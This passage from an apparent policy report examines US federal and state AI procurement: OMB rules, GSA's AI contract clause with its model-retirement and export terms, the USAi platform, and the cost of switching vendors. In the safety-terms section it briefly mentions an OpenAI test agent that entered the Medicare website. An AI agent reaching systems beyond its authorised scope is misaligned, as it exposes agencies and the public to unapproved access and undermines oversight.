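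Evidence of compliance is indirect and not encouraging. Agencies had until late December 2025 to update their purchasing procedures, but in April 2026 GAO still found officials struggling with contract terms for AI. In October 2026 the health department asked to continue its Claude deployment without competition. OMB strongly encourages agencies to describe the result they want so that different products can compete, but it doesn't require this, so the department may not have broken any rule.

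Few provisions in state AI contracts, which OMB's rules do not cover, deal with AI in particular. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77 percent of the provisions, while 5.3 percent concerned transparency and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability. Because these are shares of provisions, the last two would look small even if every contract had one good clause on each subject. Some contracts ran for a decade or more.

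OMB also left out common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, but it thought word-processing software used mainly for its AI would probably be covered. Microsoft's Copilot falls between the two, and it may be one of the hardest AI products to switch away from.

### Defense AI and Congress

M-25-22 does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. It therefore did not cover Claude's work on classified networks, and it probably excludes much of the Pentagon's other AI, even though the Pentagon dominates federal AI contracting.

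In December 2024, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt proposed the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. Schmitt had criticized the Pentagon's dependence on Microsoft seven months earlier. The bill would have required the Pentagon to use a competitive process when buying cloud services, data infrastructure or foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. It would also have protected the government's rights over its data. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

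A law like this would mostly help offices choosing a supplier for a new system, since an office like NAVSEA would still have to rebuild its old system. The bill also would not have stopped Hegseth from excluding Anthropic, because he relied on separate laws about supply chain risk.

### GSA's standard clause for AI contracts

GSA has turned part of OMB's policy into contract language. It circulated drafts in January and March 2026 and formally requested comments on June 17, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final clause in late September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and officials may add it to existing ones, Will reported. GSA adopted it as a "deviation" from its own regulations, which let it act before finishing the formal rulemaking.

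The clause helps most with testing a new model. Before a vendor retires or replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may also run its own automated tests on the system its employees use. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private companies to copy both terms but notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

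An agency can test a successor in thirty days but can rarely bring in a new vendor that quickly. Gemini's approval for less sensitive data took at least six weeks, even on FedRAMP's fast track. The thirty-day window therefore helps an agency choose between vendors it has already authorized.

An agency can also get less warning if it buys through an intermediary. When another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor model. An agency that buys a document tool built on Claude from a small firm can't get more warning than Anthropic gives that firm.

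The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to let agencies export all their data, including past conversations, uploaded files and custom knowledge bases, in a form complete enough to rebuild in another system. This addressed Tillipman's worry that employees stay with a chatbot because their projects are in it. However, the draft also allowed an agency and a vendor to revise these terms in individual orders, so a vendor could have asked an agency that already depended on it to accept weaker export terms.

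At the end of a contract, the vendor must delete government data and anything it built for the agency, including models it fine-tuned (adjusted) with the agency's own examples. Deletion protects confidential information, but the next vendor will have to repeat the work. Owning a fine-tuned version of Claude or GPT would help an agency little anyway, because that version can't run without the underlying model, which belongs to the vendor, so the agency needs to keep the examples and the tests.

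If an agency ends an order because the vendor failed to meet its obligations, GSA also caps the vendor's liability for removing the product at 25 percent of the order's value. The vendor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order, even if the move cost $3 million, and at most 25 cents on a one-dollar order.

### Safety terms in the clause

Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). They must also tell the agency within seven days of identifying a change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers materially worse. Because this notice comes after the change, an agency needs its own tests to catch problems earlier. The duty would probably not have covered the OpenAI test agent that entered the Medicare website.

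The government may suspend a language model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension could last only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. An agency will hesitate to use this power if it has no replacement for the model, so a second authorized product makes the power much more useful.

GSA retreated on the issue that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. The March draft of its proposed AI contract clause gave the government a license to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The June draft dropped the license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

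Some civil liberties groups worry about how officials will use their right under the clause to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the term could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political pressure than the drafts but still some, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). An agency that can easily switch vendors can insist on models that suit the administration as well as on safer ones.

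### What the companies objected to

Technology companies mostly objected to being responsible for models they did not control. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

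Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to run AI, objected to the clause's effect on open models. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see the government's data or have a contract with the government, and if it had to meet the clause's conditions, contractors could not use its model. Microsoft shared the concern, and Nvidia cited a letter from more than 230 companies arguing that open-weight models help users avoid lock-in to one provider. Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir all have a commercial interest in a wide choice of models, since Nvidia sells the hardware and the other two sell platforms to run them on. But they have a point, because Schleswig-Holstein's pilot uses an open-weight model to avoid lock-in.

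CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, found it unclear when the June draft applied, because the draft covered any contract in which a language model "processed" government data. The final clause applies when the government is buying AI and usually excludes tools that contractors use only internally. It also explicitly covers AI in document and productivity software, while M-25-22 is vague about such software.

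GSA answered much of the rest. Subcontractors now have to follow the clause only if they handle government data, and the main contractor has to use its "best efforts" in vetting them. Contractors do not have to apply the rules on foreign control to fully open models, whose developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights, but they do have to apply them to open-weight models. Most of the open models an agency would want as an alternative are open-weight, including the OpenAI model in Schleswig-Holstein's pilot, though an American developer should find the rules on foreign control easy to meet.

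### Do the conditions favor large vendors?

Much of the compliance work costs about the same whether a company has one federal customer or a hundred. The clause requires records of subcontractors' compliance, logs that an agency can retrieve, documented deletion, and tools for government tests. If this work cost $500,000 a year, an invented figure, a company with $50 million in federal sales would spend 1 percent of that revenue on compliance, while a company with $1 million would spend half.

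Smaller firms that build on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models must answer to the agency for models they don't control, and they have little power to negotiate better terms with either company. The change to "best efforts" helps them, but an official comparing bids may still prefer the company that makes the model.

The objections of Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft are only weak evidence against this, because a rule that large companies dislike can still hurt their small rivals more. Some companies warned that they might seek government work outside GSA, which is easier for a large defense contractor than for a startup that depends on GSA's contracts.

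Limits on foreign AI also affect who can compete. The March draft banned all AI that non-US companies developed or controlled, which would have excluded the Canadian company Cohere. By June, GSA wanted contractors to reduce the risks of foreign control, according to a summary by PubKGroup, a publisher of government contracting news. A ban on foreign vendors may have security benefits, but it would leave agencies with fewer alternatives when they negotiate with American ones.

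### USAi, the government's own platform

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so that agencies could try several companies' models for free. The USAi website lists a chat assistant, a console that shows managers how staff use AI, and a single programming interface that connects an agency's software to several models. Software that uses this interface can switch models without a new connection to each vendor. As with Dataport's assistant, employees can keep the same chat window when the model changes.

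Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, says USAi saves agencies months of buying and security work (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He complained of "a lot of government agencies solving the same problems over and over". An agency still has to accept the security risk itself, but it can rely on work GSA has already done.

USAi is no longer free for federal agencies. In April, Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported that GSA would begin charging. MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* (2026) reported that the platform's budget plan for fiscal year 2027 called for agencies to cover its costs. FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* reported that in early September GSA's website listed the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", but GSA gave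 no amounts.

The fee makes USAi harder to choose for an agency that can buy ChatGPT from OpenAI at half price with no platform fee. Suppose moving between chatbots costs an agency $100,000 and USAi would cut this to $40,000. If the agency plans three years ahead, then by Section 1's formula its current vendor could charge about $33,000 a year more than an equally good rival, and USAi would reduce that markup to about $13,000. A platform fee below $20,000 a year would then pay for itself even if the agency never switched. The real benefit is probably smaller, because GSA's government-wide prices already stop a vendor from raising the price for one agency.

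It is hard to tell how many agencies would pay. In October Palmer described a shift from several small pilots to "operational use" but, according to Bracken, did not name the agencies. A year of free use may have attracted people who will not pay.

### Does the platform remove the dependence?

USAi makes an agency less dependent on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic but more dependent on GSA. Depending on GSA is probably better, because it has no shareholders who would profit from raising prices on customers who can't easily leave. But GSA may run short of money or staff, as FedRAMP did, and it may follow orders that an agency disagrees with.

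During the dispute with Anthropic, GSA suspended Claude on USAi the same day President Trump told agencies to stop using it. Agencies with other models in the same service could switch to them at once, but they could not decide for themselves whether to keep Claude or how long to take replacing it. GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon control similar to GSA's.

USAi does not replace an agency's cloud services. The agency's databases, logins and documents often sit with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the Navy found that connections of this kind made Azure hard to leave. A shared interface also helps less with features that only one vendor offers. Staff who build workflows with a tool like Claude Code, as users of the Pentagon's Maven system did, become attached to that tool no matter which platform gives them access to the model.

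### How easy is it to swap a model?

Models look much easier to replace than clouds or office software. Dataport replaced a model without replacing its assistant, and the Treasury removed Claude within about a week. Paying by the token with no minimum purchase lets an agency try a second vendor on a single task, and several companies sell chatbots that can draft a letter well enough. If models are that easy to replace, early vendors have little hold on agencies and most of these remedies solve a small problem.

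The main evidence on the other side is Maven, where one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement would take 12 to 18 months. These cases involve different kinds of work, and the Treasury's figure covers only the time it took to remove Claude, while the Maven estimate covers approval of a full replacement. How hard it is to change models depends on how much the agency has built around them, as the table shows.

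| What changes with the model | Chatbot for drafting letters | Agent connected to agency systems | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Minor edits | Rewriting for each step | Keeping them outside the vendor's product |
| Tests | A few sample letters | Hundreds of cases, including failures | Agency-owned tests and the 30-day window |
| Connected tools | Few or none | Rebuilding or checking each connection | Open formats and USAi's single interface |
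| Stored projects and fine-tuning | Exporting files | Repeating the fine-tuning | Export rights and saved training examples |
| Security approval | Often already done | New review of what the agent can reach | Reused approvals and USAi |
| Staff habits | Some retraining | Retraining people who supervise the agent | A chat window that stays the same |

Vendors also force customers to change models. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire one version of its Sonnet model on November 30, which gave them 61 days, as Zava noted. OpenAI also planned to close Evals, its tool for testing models, on November 30. Customers had to move any tests they kept in Evals, so an agency that followed OMB's rule and kept its test data away from vendors had less to rebuild.

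A forced change weakens the incumbent's hold because the agency must do some of the switching work even if it stays. This probably happened with IBM's old mainframes. Suppose switching chatbots costs $100,000, including $40,000 for rewriting prompts and testing. If moving to the vendor's own successor model takes the same $40,000 of work, leaving costs only $60,000 more than staying, and the premium the vendor can charge over three years falls from about $33,000 a year to $20,000. If the successor behaves much like the old model and needs only $15,000 of work, leaving costs $85,000 more. The best time to compare vendors is therefore just before a model is retired, provided the agency has already authorized an alternative.

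Switching vendors is likely to get harder as agencies move from chatbots to agents. An agency can judge the letters a rival's chatbot drafts by reading them, but a rival's agent has to look up the right records, use the right tools and stop at the right point, and few people may remember how the old agent was meant to do this. GSA's clause offers some help because it requires a vendor to give the agency a summary of the steps its system took and the sources it used, which the agency could turn into tests for a replacement. But the requirement covers only steps that the system records, and a vendor that lacks the required functions when it wins the contract may supply an interim substitute while it makes its best efforts to build them.
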